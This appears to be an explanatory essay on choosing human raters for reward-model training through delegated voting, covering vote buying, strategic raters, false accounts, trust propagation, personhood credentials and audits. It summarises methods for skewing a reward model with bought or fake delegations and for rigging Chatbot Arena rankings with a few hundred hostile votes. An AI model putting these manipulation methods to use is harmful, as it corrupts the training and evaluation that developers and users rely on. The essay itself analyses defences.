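A lottery can do better even for one seat, which matters if a developer needs a single rater for, say, a rare language. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2025) gives a rule for a developer who has a guess about who is most popular, perhaps from the previous round. If each person names one other, the rule always picks the most-named person when the guess is right, and otherwise picks someone with, on average, at least half as many nominations.

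An impartial rule doesn't prevent deals. Two people in different groups can agree to name each other, and each gains a nomination. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that also prevents pairs from gaining through such deals can't guarantee more than k/(n − 1) of the best total. For 145 seats and 10,000 people that is 1.45%, about what a panel drawn entirely at random would achieve. An impartial rule doesn't discourage people from selling their nominations either, because a participant with no chance of a seat loses nothing by naming whoever pays.

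If a seat is worth $230 more than a rater's time, the developer could in principle pay $230 to every unsuccessful candidate, so that nobody would have a reason to lie to win a seat. With 3,000 candidates for 145 seats, this would cost about $657,000, more than six times the rating budget. Alon and colleagues note that the developer only needs to pay candidates who could have won by lying, but that in the worst case this is every unsuccessful candidate.

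### Impartiality along a chain

Impartiality is harder to achieve when people can pass their votes on, because one person's choice can move thousands of votes. In *Incentive-Compatible Selection Mechanisms for Forests*, Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2020) study how to fill one seat in a network without loops, where each person names at most one other. A person's following is that person plus everyone whose chain of delegations reaches them. They seek an impartial lottery whose winner has a large following on average.

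No such lottery can guarantee more than 80% of the largest following. Suppose there are two people, Ada and Ben. If neither names the other, their positions are identical, so each wins with some probability α, and the expected following is 2α out of a possible 1. If Ada then names Ben, her chance must stay at α, so Ben's is at most 1 − α. Ben's following is now 2 and Ada's is 1, so the expected following is at most 2 − α out of a possible 2. Raising α increases the fraction achieved in the first case but lowers the limit in the second. The best guarantee is therefore at α = 0.4, where both are 80%.

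Babichenko and colleagues' lotteries guarantee about 36%. One of them is open only to people who would have the largest following if they withdrew their delegation. In the ten-person network, leaving out the loop between H and I, those people are D and E. E's chance of the seat is ½ × log₂(7/4), or about 40%, because E has a following of seven and the largest following below E is D's, at four. D's chance is 50%, because D would be the only candidate if D withdrew their delegation. The seat stays empty 10% of the time.

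D is therefore more likely to get the seat than E, the person D chose. That removes D's reason to withhold the delegation, but it would puzzle the three people whose votes D passed on to E. *Incentive-Compatible Selection Mechanisms for Forests* describes another lottery that always fills the seat but favours larger followings less consistently.

*Incentive Compatible Mechanism for Influential Agent Selection* (2021) raises the guarantee to a half, assuming that people may hide whom they trust but can't invent ties. *Incentive-Compatible Selection for One or Two Influentials* (2023) extends the approach to two seats, which is still far fewer than 145. None of these lotteries produces weights for a training loss.

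A simpler solution is to draw the candidates by lot before anyone delegates. The people who delegate can't win a seat and the candidates don't nominate anyone, so nobody can affect their own chances through a nomination. This rules out onward delegation, but it avoids a problem that is very hard to solve when delegations form chains.

### Markets for delegated votes

DAOs already have open markets for delegations. One of the busiest serves Arbitrum, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Token holders delegate to a company called LobbyFi, which sells the combined votes to whoever pays, one decision at a time.

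The Arbitrum Foundation, in *DAO Discussion*, describes how a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, to have 19.3 million votes cast for one candidate in the election of an oversight committee. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. LobbyFi's published reasoning was that the seat came with a year's pay and a bonus worth about 66 ether in total, so 5 ether was under 8% of what the winner stood to earn. A buyer had paid 0.0652 ether for 20.1 million votes on an earlier proposal, so the price of roughly the same number of votes was about 77 times higher when a well-paid seat was at stake.

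The candidate wrote that he hadn't asked for the votes and, because the ballots were secret, couldn't confirm that he had received them. Another participant in the discussion said the purchase didn't win the seat. A third said the sale was public, so other delegates could respond by voting for someone else.

Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, report that LobbyFi usually charges about 1% of the expected gain when a decision has a clear beneficiary. At that rate, a delegation worth $10 to a rater would sell for 10 cents, and all 10,000 delegations would cost $1,000. The actual price would probably be higher, because a buyer in a rating scheme would have to find and pay thousands of people, while about 98% of LobbyFi's votes came from one account.

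That is the usual argument that spreading votes out protects against bribery, and *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) makes it for DAOs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, adds that small holders may sell their votes cheaply because they have little to lose and little effect on the result. A buyer can instead bribe a powerful delegate. If one rater has 40% of the weight, bribing that rater buys more influence than buying 3,999 separate delegations.

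Some buyers in these markets want only the influence. In 2022, two DAOs that had lost about $21 million in a hack wanted a third, Tribe DAO, to repay the victims. They publicly offered its members about 10 cents a token, a total of more than $9 million, to delegate votes in favour of repayment. Tribe DAO then voted to repay. Nobody gained a paid seat, so changing delegates' pay would not have discouraged the buyers. Colebrander and Nave discuss the offer as a possible example of vote buying for a good cause, though the buyers also stood to recover their own money.

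Colebrander and Nave rate the risk to Arbitrum from direct bribes as moderate, partly because LobbyFi's 19.3 million votes are only about a tenth of the nearly 200 million cast on major proposals. A reward model would be more sensitive, since a purchase too small to change most votes could still noticeably change a chatbot. Suppose honest raters split evenly on whether a chatbot should recommend a brand of painkiller, and a buyer controls 10% of the weight. The split becomes 55 to 45, which gives a reward gap of 0.20. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the paid-for answer by about seven.

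Arbitrum's members disagree about how to handle vote buying. The Foundation would prefer to discourage it, while many delegates argue that a ban would only make it secret. *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* proposes dropping a policy on responsible voting because vote-buying services have made it unenforceable. AGV, an Arbitrum body with a council elected by the DAO's token holders, proposed a second vote by token holders whenever purchased votes decide who wins a seat.

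These responses work only if participants can see the sale. blockful's *Governance Security* gives a company's account of buying votes in an election for Arbitrum's Security Council to demonstrate the risk. The company announced the purchase within minutes, and delegates who had held back votes then kept it out of the top six. Participants in a rating scheme are unlikely to watch so closely, and they could not see a private payment. Sealing delegations, as Li and Pournaras propose, would stop a buyer from checking a purchase during the voting, but the buyer could still check it once the delegations became public.

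### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who wants influence can also get more of it without buying anything. Suppose Nadia has 20% of the weight and prefers the more cautious medical answer in 60% of comparisons, while the other raters split evenly. If she rates honestly, 52% of the weighted ratings favour caution, which gives a reward gap of 0.08. If she picks the cautious answer every time, the share rises to 60% and the gap to 0.41, so her mild preference counts about five times as much.

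*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this mathematically. Each of k raters judges a fixed set of comparisons and wants the trained model to suit their own preferences. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Neither of the two existing methods the paper examines is strategyproof. In its example, a rater who disagrees strongly with everyone else pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, and the resulting model is almost worthless to the group as a whole.

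Making the method fully strategyproof is no solution. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. For a panel of 145, that is below 1%. Their proof uses a classic result in voting theory that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for everyone else. This worst case is over all possible preferences, so the researchers add assumptions about which behaviours the model can learn.

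The method estimates a separate reward function for each rater and takes the median across raters on every feature. To allow for uncertainty, it considers all the medians that fit the data and trains the model to do well on the least favourable one. A rater can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater judges more comparisons.

The five raters from the earlier example show how a median resists exaggeration. Suppose it applies their weights, and that their honest ratings imply these reward gaps in favour of caution:

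| Rater | Weight | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 2.0 |
| Q | 25 | 0.5 |
| R | 20 | 0 |
| S | 10 | −0.5 |
| T | 5 | −1.0 |

The weighted average is 0.83, and the weighted median is Q's 0.5. If P exaggerates and reports a gap of 10, the average rises to 4.03 while the median stays at 0.5. But if P buys 11 delegations from R's followers, P has 51% of the weight and the median becomes P's figure. Using a median therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate but makes buying a majority very valuable. It also means giving up the aim of matching the proportions of opinion in the population, since everyone on the same side of the median could become more extreme without changing the result.

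The method also needs far more data than a typical project would collect. Part of the bound on its error grows with k × √(d/n), where k is the number of raters, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. That part is small only if n is much larger than k²d. With 145 raters, k² alone is 21,025, but each rater in the running example judges only 345 comparisons. The bound may be pessimistic, but at this scale it gives no useful guarantee.

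### Rushed and automated ratings

Many paid raters have no interest in influencing the model and just want to finish. At $2 a comparison, a rater earns $30 an hour by spending four minutes on each and $120 by spending one. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, but it doesn't make raters concentrate.

Random answers shrink the reward gap that the model learns between two responses. Suppose careful raters prefer one response 80% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 1.39. If half the ratings are random clicks, that share falls to 65% and the gap to 0.62. When one final delegate holds much of the weight, that person clicking at random when tired can shrink the gaps across the whole dataset.

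A rater who asks a chatbot for the answers does a different kind of damage. Cox reported that people rating for OpenAI had been fired for using AI to do the work. If 44 of 145 equally weighted raters always copied the same chatbot's choice, they would act as one rater with 30% of the weight, and the effective number of raters would fall from 145 to about 10. They would also breach the trust of their followers, because software would be making the choices instead of the person each follower authorised. A rater who lends the account to someone else breaches that trust in the same way.

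Checks on raters must catch carelessness without penalizing unpopular views. A bonus for agreeing with other raters would penalize those views. If raters split 80 to 20 on a question, someone in the minority would match a random colleague 20% of the time by answering honestly and 80% of the time by giving the majority's answer. A fairer check is to show a rater the same pair of responses twice, days apart and in the opposite order, and see whether their choices match. This would expose random clicking but not chatbot use, since a chatbot may be more consistent than a person. Catching chatbot use probably requires supervised sessions or monitoring software like Mercor's, which would deter some of the people whom others most want as raters.

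Delegation might make raters more careful, since they may not want to let down friends who chose them. Nobody has tested this with raters, and most followers would never see the work. The developer could give them some evidence of its quality by publishing each rater's results on the repeated pairs before people renew their delegations.

### The case for paying raters

Without pay, the panel would consist of people with 23 hours to spare. A retired teacher could accept a seat, but a single parent with two jobs would have to refuse, no matter how many neighbours had chosen them. Those neighbours' votes would then pass to someone with more free time, and the panel would lose the experience the neighbours had chosen the parent for.

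The level of pay also affects who takes part. In the Ugandan recruitment study, richer men turned up less often, perhaps because the small rewards mattered less to them. At $30 an hour, someone who usually earns $15 would double their wage, while a nurse who usually earns $50 would take a $20 cut. Matching each rater's usual wage would make a seat equally attractive to both and give neither a financial reason to buy one. But it would mean paying the nurse more than three times as much for the same work, which is hard to justify on a panel meant to treat people as equals. A flat rate with help for childcare and lost shifts seems easier to defend, even though it leaves some people with a reason to compete for seats.

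Leaving raters unpaid wouldn't keep money out of the process either. A company that wanted a chatbot to favour its products could still bribe them, and a $500 bribe would tempt an unpaid volunteer at least as much as a rater who already receives $690.

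## Anonymous participants: false accounts, secret delegations and accountability

Users of an AI system usually sign up online, and one person can open several accounts. A rater can therefore delegate to themselves from false accounts instead of buying delegations from real users. Gaining influence by running many false accounts is called a Sybil attack.

Anonymity can mean three things in a rating scheme. The developer may not know who the participants are, which makes Sybil attacks possible. Delegations may be secret, so nobody can see who trusts whom. Ratings may also be secret, so people can't see how their final delegate judges. A scheme can have one kind of anonymity without the others. A polling station checks identities but keeps votes secret, while blockchain organisations publish every delegation without knowing who owns the accounts. Voting theorists also use the word in an unrelated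 sense. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin call a rule anonymous if renaming the voters changes nothing, and such a rule gives a false account the same say as a real person.

### What false accounts can do

The basic count gives every account one vote, so 100 false accounts add 100 votes. If J, who has a weight of 1 in the ten-person network, opens 100 accounts that all delegate to J, J's weight rises to 101. E still has 7, and J now holds 94% of the total.

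A false account that delegates its vote needs to act only once. It then adds to its delegate's influence over every comparison the delegate judges, without rating anything itself. In a direct vote, an attacker has to use each account again for every decision.

A much smaller attack would still affect a reward model. Suppose 10,000 honest participants are evenly split on a question and an attacker adds 1,000 accounts. The weighted split becomes 6,000 to 5,000, which gives a reward gap of ln(6/5) ≈ 0.18. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the attacker's preferred answer by about six.

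A cap on each rater's weight wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could run several rater accounts and divide the false delegations among them. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) proves a similar result for rules meant to curb large token holders. Under quadratic voting, for example, someone with 10,000 tokens gets √10,000 = 100 votes. Suppose that each account costs one token in fees. If the holder splits the tokens among 5,000 accounts, each has one token left after fees and casts one vote, for a total of 5,000. With a tokens, a set-up cost of p and fees of c per account, the best split gives

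(a − p) / (2√c)

votes. Apart from the set-up cost, this is proportional to the number of tokens, so the square root no longer restrains anyone willing to split their holdings. The proof covers every rule under which votes grow more slowly as holdings rise. A cap or a discount for popular raters therefore works only if the developer can tell how many people are behind the accounts.

### Anonymous votes on AI outputs

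Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, shows how few hostile votes an attack may need. A user enters a prompt, sees two unnamed models' responses and picks the better one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, much as developers do when training reward models.

To help a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its responses. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that a simple classifier that counts words could do this with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The paper also simulated attacks using the leaderboard's past votes. Moving one model from second place to first took 696 hostile votes, although it already had 20,071 genuine ones. The attacker would have had to enter about 45,000 prompts to cast them, because the model appeared in few of the pairs.

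*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) replayed about 1.7 million votes and found that a few hundred new ones could be enough to improve a model's ranking if the attacker also voted on pairs that didn't include that model. The defences it tested reduced the problem without solving it.

These were simulations, and the site's operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no real attempt. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and software to detect malicious users, and it was adding logins and further bot checks. A developer would also have the advantage of choosing which comparisons each rater sees. But someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a brand doesn't have to identify the model, because the brand is visible in the response. Limits on voting speed also do little against accounts that delegate once and then stay inactive.

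### When honest people stay away

Delegation can help honest people resist false accounts, because false accounts always take part and most honest people don't. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) give an example with two false accounts and three honest people. All three honest people want to keep the status quo, but two of them abstain, so the false accounts win by two votes to one. If those two had delegated to the third, the status quo would have won by three votes to two.

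The paper's remedy is to add virtual votes for the status quo. Let σ be the share of all accounts that are false and μ the share that belong to honest people who don't vote. Virtual votes equal to σ cancel the false accounts' votes for a change. But the false accounts might instead vote to keep the status quo, and honest people should still be able to change it. The honest people who vote must then outnumber the false accounts and the virtual votes combined:

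1 − σ − μ > 2σ, or 3σ + μ < 1

This assumes that honest people abstain at random. If abstainers and voters have different views, the condition tightens to 3σ + 2μ < 1. With random abstention and μ = 90%, a system can tolerate false accounts only up to 3.3% of the total. If everyone who abstains delegates to the active voter closest to their own position, the limit rises to one-third, however few people vote. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives the same limit for full participation.

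That is a tenfold improvement, but it requires nearly all absent users to delegate to someone whose views are close to their own. Few users are likely to join a trust network. The method also needs a status quo. A developer could use the chatbot's current behaviour as the status quo when asking whether it should express political views, but a comparison between two new responses has no default answer.

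### How Tournesol limits false accounts

Tournesol, the recommendation platform that already spreads trust through a network, is the closest working system. Its scoring software, Solidago, has to handle contributors who register freely online. Contributors compare videos instead of chatbot responses and can't delegate their votes. The developers list liquid democracy as future work.

Solidago first bases trust on each contributor's email address. An account starts with some trust if it has a verified address at a domain where it is hard for one person to get many addresses, such as a university's. Other accounts start with none. Contributors can then vouch for one another, which, unlike delegating, doesn't give away their own vote.

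A rule called LipschiTrust spreads trust along the vouches. It resembles EigenTrust, a method from 2003 for finding reliable computers in file-sharing networks, in which trust flows from each participant to those they trust until the scores settle. Under EigenTrust, someone who names only one other participant gives that participant all the trust they pass on. LipschiTrust holds some back by acting as if everyone had also given five vouches to nobody. If all vouches are equally strong, the trust of account v is

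t(v) = min(1, s(v) + 0.8 × Σ t(u) / (5 + n(u)))

where s(v) is the account's starting trust, the sum runs over everyone u who vouches for v, and n(u) is the number of vouches u has given. Someone with a trust of 1 who vouches for one person passes on 0.8/6 = 0.13. If they vouch for five people, each gets 0.08.

This limits the damage that any one account can do. Removing all of u's vouches takes at most 0.8 × t(u) from the people u vouched for. They in turn pass on less, which takes at most 0.64 × t(u) from the next people along, and so on. The total change is at most

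(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) × t(u) = 4 × t(u)

If J has a trust of 1 and vouches for 100 false accounts, or even a million, those accounts can add at most 4 to the total, however they vouch for one another. But this protection depends on the email check, because an attacker who obtains 100 verified addresses has 100 trusted accounts, each of which can vouch for more.

### From trust to voting rights

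If only trusted accounts counted, newcomers would have no say. Solidago therefore gives contributors to a video's score a minimum voting right, even if their trust is lower. It sets this minimum as high as it can while keeping the total extra voting rights for that video within

2 + 0.1 × the total trust of the contributors who rated it

Suppose that 100 fully trusted contributors and 50 newcomers with no trust rate the same video. The limit is 2 + 10 = 12, so each newcomer gets a voting right of 0.24. If an attacker adds 1,000 false accounts, the limit stays at 12, which is 10.7% of all voting rights on that video, so the attacker can't take over the score. But 1,050 accounts now share the 12, so the real newcomers' combined voting rights fall from 12 to 0.57, and they lose almost all their influence on the score.

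The limit is weak when few trusted people rate an item. If their trust adds up to only 1, the others can together receive 2.1, or 68% of the total. Popular videos attract many raters, but a reward model's training data may include only one rater per comparison. A developer would have to apply the limit to the whole dataset, or at least to each topic.

Contributors then compare pairs of videos, indicating which one Tournesol should recommend more and how strongly they prefer it. Solidago fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to each contributor's comparisons separately to get their score for each video. It puts these scores on a common scale, because some people use extreme scores more readily than others. Finally, it combines the scores using a method that limits each contributor's influence on the result according to their voting rights.

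A reward model has a harder task because it has to score responses that nobody has rated. A developer could still use Solidago's first half, the email checks and vouches, to decide how much each participant's vote counts in a trust network.

### People whom nobody verified can trust

Rules like LipschiTrust limit false accounts by favouring people who are close to verified ones. Suppose that in the ten-person network only A and J have verified accounts, both start with a trust of 1, and each delegation also counts as a vouch.

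| Person | Trust comes from | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| A, J | verified account | 1 each |
| D | A's vouch | 0.13 |
| E | D's vouch | about 0.02 |
| B, C, F, G, H, I | nobody | 0 |

Six people support E and J was named by nobody, but E's score is less than a fiftieth of J's. Even if B and C were verified too, E's score would be only 0.05, because D passes on so little. H and I score nothing because they vouch only for each other and can't be distinguished under the rule from two false accounts doing the same.

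A developer could reduce the harm to E by keeping trust and delegation separate. LipschiTrust would set the weight of each participant's own vote, and delegations would then pass on that weight in full. E would have a weight of 1 + 0.13 + 0.02 = 1.15, slightly more than J's weight of 1. J's 100 false accounts would still add nothing unless someone vouched for them. If only J did, they would add at most 4.

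The other six people would still have no say. In a real network, they would tend to be people without a university or company email address who know few people with one. Their exclusion could be worse than the loss of votes along delegation chains, because it happens before they have chosen anyone. Minimum voting rights would give them some say, but as the Tournesol example shows, an attacker could reduce it to almost nothing.

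### Proof of personhood

If the developer could confirm that each account belonged to a different person, it wouldn't need to estimate trust from vouches. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this without learning who the people are. An issuer, such as a tax authority, checks that someone is a real person and gives them at most one digital credential. The holder then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a valid credential. This cryptographic method shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

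A credential produces a different pseudonym for each website, but always the same one for a given website. A website can therefore refuse a second account or keep out someone it has banned. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and websites can't link one person's accounts across services, even if they all cooperate.

Adler and colleagues argue that easier checks often fail. Capable AI can solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots out, and it can generate the face shown in a selfie or video call. One person can also have several phone numbers or email addresses. A credential is harder to obtain in bulk because the issuer can require people to appear in person or show a physical document.

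Credentials would make a cap on raters' weight effective again, because one person could no longer pose as ten. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful. But if a rating scheme accepts credentials from five issuers, a person who has all five might open five accounts. Five accounts are far better than thousands, but the scheme would still favour people who can meet more issuers' requirements.

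Access will also be unequal. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) discusses schemes that scan people's irises, which some people will refuse, while checks based on government documents exclude people without any. Suppose that 70% of a minority and 95% of everyone else obtain a credential. A minority that makes up 30% of the population will then make up only 24% of eligible participants. A developer could normally correct this by giving the minority's votes more weight, but it can't tell which votes those are if the credential reveals nothing about its holder. Participants would have to disclose their group separately, and anyone could lie.

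A credential also doesn't show that its holder makes their own choices. Someone could rent their credential to a rater for a few dollars, and the account would still pass every check. Proof of personhood therefore turns the problem of false accounts back into one of bought delegations, though an attacker must at least find and pay real people.

### Delegations that nobody can see yet

Secrecy makes buying delegations harder, because a buyer can't tell whether the seller kept the bargain. Li and Pournaras propose keeping delegations secret until a fixed time and then publishing them all. Each voter submits a ranked list of delegates and, if they wish, a fallback ballot for use if every delegate on the list fails. The procedure has four steps:

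1. The voter's software encrypts the submission with a new key and pads it to a standard length, so that outsiders can't tell whether it contains any delegations.
2. It splits the key into pieces and gives them to a committee. A set number of pieces is needed to rebuild the key, so a few dishonest members can't open anything early.
3. It posts the encrypted submission on a public ledger, where nobody can alter or remove it.
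4. When the time comes, the committee publishes its pieces. Anyone can then decrypt all the submissions, follow the delegations and check the weights.

A buyer could demand proof by asking for the encrypted submission and the random numbers that went into it. The voter can hand these over and later post a new submission with a different choice. Only the last submission counts, and the buyer can't tell whether it contains the same choice as the first. Li and Pournaras prove that this works as long as the encryption is secure and the buyer allows a second submission. If the buyer forbids a second, the developer can defeat the demand by having everyone's software resubmit on a fixed schedule. A buyer who takes over the voter's account can still control the vote.

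Secrecy until the count may also reduce herding, in which people choose delegates because others have already chosen them. Li and Pournaras tested this by extending their simulation of delegation in the Swiss town of Aarau. When delegations were secret, people chose delegates similar to themselves, as in the original simulation. When they were visible, the simulation multiplied a delegate's chance of being chosen by (1 + delegations already received)^h, where h is the strength of herding.

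The most popular delegate received 14% of first choices when delegations were secret and 64% when they were visible and herding was strong (h = 1.5). In a separate model, 150 voters could pass on the delegations they received. When delegations were secret, power was as concentrated as it would be among about ten equally weighted delegates, and the largest delegate held about 24% of it. When delegations were visible, one person held nearly all the power.

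The simulation sets h to zero whenever delegations are secret, so these results don't show that secrecy prevents herding. No one has measured h in a delegation network. Li and Pournaras cite estimates between 0 and 1.5 for other online networks, as well as experiments in which visible popularity attracted more support. Secrecy would hide the number of delegations a rater has, but not whether the rater is already famous. Participants would probably lose little useful information, though, since people in the experiment by Mooers and colleagues hardly reacted to such numbers.

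### When popular raters drop out

Concentration also matters if delegates don't vote. Li and Pournaras cite a study of 18 DAOs in which delegates voted on only about a third of proposals on average. They tested the damage this could do using the Aarau data and participatory budgeting elections from the public collection Pabulib. They removed the 30% of delegates with the most delegations and measured the share of the electorate whose votes were lost.

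| Design | Aarau, secret | Aarau, visible | Five Pabulib elections, secret | Five Pabulib elections, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 30.2% | 50.6% | 26.2% | 48.9% |
| Ranked backups | 20.7% | 41.5% | 16.8% | 43.2% |
| Ranked backups and fallback ballots | about 3% | about 3% | about 3% | about 3% |

The study's main result is that, with secret delegations, adding ranked backups and fallback ballots cuts average vote loss over 20 Pabulib elections from 26% to 3%. Its figures for visible delegations assume strong herding, and show a loss of up to 49% when voters have one delegate each.

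In these simulations, fallback ballots are the main reason few votes are lost when delegates fail. Delegates make up a tenth of the electorate, so when 30% of them fail, 3% of voters fail to cast a ballot. Everyone else's vote still counts, whether or not delegations are secret, because people who lose all their delegates vote for themselves.

People can't fill in fallback ballots for responses that don't exist yet, so the results with ranked backups are the relevant ones for a rating scheme. In those results, visible delegations and strong herding roughly double the loss in Aarau and raise it by even more in the Pabulib elections. Ranking more backups also reduces the loss, which fell to 7.7% in Aarau with secret delegations when everyone ranked three delegates. But people who know only one suitable rater may not be able to rank three.

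### What followers can check

Secrecy makes it harder to hold raters to account. Public voting may have restrained the Pirate Party's most powerful members. But if followers never see a rater's work, they have no reason to withdraw their trust, even if the rater clicks at random.

Publishing every rating would solve this, but it would expose raters to pressure. Li and Pournaras cite the 2016 US Electoral College, whose members faced organised campaigns and death threats over their votes. Raters who judge a chatbot's answers about abortion or a war could face similar pressure. Tournesol lets contributors keep their ratings private, but Solidago then halves their voting rights. This encourages openness, but it reduces the influence of people who could lose a job or be put in danger because of their opinions.

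Publication would also help bribers, since anything that helps a rater's followers learn how the rater judged also helps someone bribing the rater. Suppose that the developer publishes a random tenth of all ratings, and that a company has bribed a rater to favour its product in 30 comparisons. If the rater judges honestly anyway, and honest judgement goes against the product each time, the company has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of seeing at least one of the 30 ratings and finding out. If the rater instead does as the company asked, followers have the same chance of seeing at least one of the 30.

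Parliamentary democracies avoid part of this problem by keeping citizens' ballots secret while representatives usually vote in public. In liquid democracy, D has both roles, receiving votes and passing them on. If D's delegation is secret, A can't find out that E is judging on A's behalf, but if it is public, a vote buyer can check that D delegated as agreed. If the developer draws candidates by lot before anyone delegates, the roles are separate again, because those who delegate hold no one else's votes.

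Delegations could also stay secret until the rating is finished, because the developer doesn't need the weights to fill the seats. Neither the raters nor anyone who wanted to bribe them would know how much weight each rater had. Before the deadline, the developer could publish each rater's judgements on a set of test comparisons, and participants could secretly change their delegate. The test comparisons should look like the rest, so that raters can't behave well only on the ones that will be published.

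Li and Pournaras's system would publish every delegation under the participant's pseudonym after the deadline. Anyone could then check the raters' weights, but someone buying delegations could also wait to pay until they had confirmed the purchase. Li and Pournaras also describe an earlier system in which each voter privately passes an anonymous credential to a delegate, so nobody ever learns who chose whom. Because the public can't audit those delegations, people would have to take the raters' weights on trust.

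### Independent audits

An independent auditor could check what the public can't see and publish only the conclusions. Small samples are often enough. If 5% of a rater's judgements are clearly careless, checking 60 of their 345 comparisons gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. To find false accounts, the auditor should concentrate on the followers of the raters with the most weight. If 30% of a rater's followers are false, an auditor who asks ten of them, chosen at random, to prove who they are has a 97% chance of picking at least one false account. A random sample of all accounts would have to be much larger if most of the false ones followed a single rater.

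The auditor would also have to check the training. Even if anyone can recompute the raters' weights, outsiders can't see whether the developer used them in the loss or left out ratings it disliked. A developer that chose and paid its own auditor could still claim the authority of a public vote while controlling the result. Participants could choose the auditor instead, but they would need a separate vote with the same protection against false accounts.

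For ordinary topics such as cooking or travel, publishing raters' judgements under pseudonyms seems worth the small risk of pressure or bribery. For politics, medicine and products that companies want to promote, keeping individual ratings secret and letting an auditor inspect them is safer, although participants then have to rely on the auditor's account of how their delegate judged.
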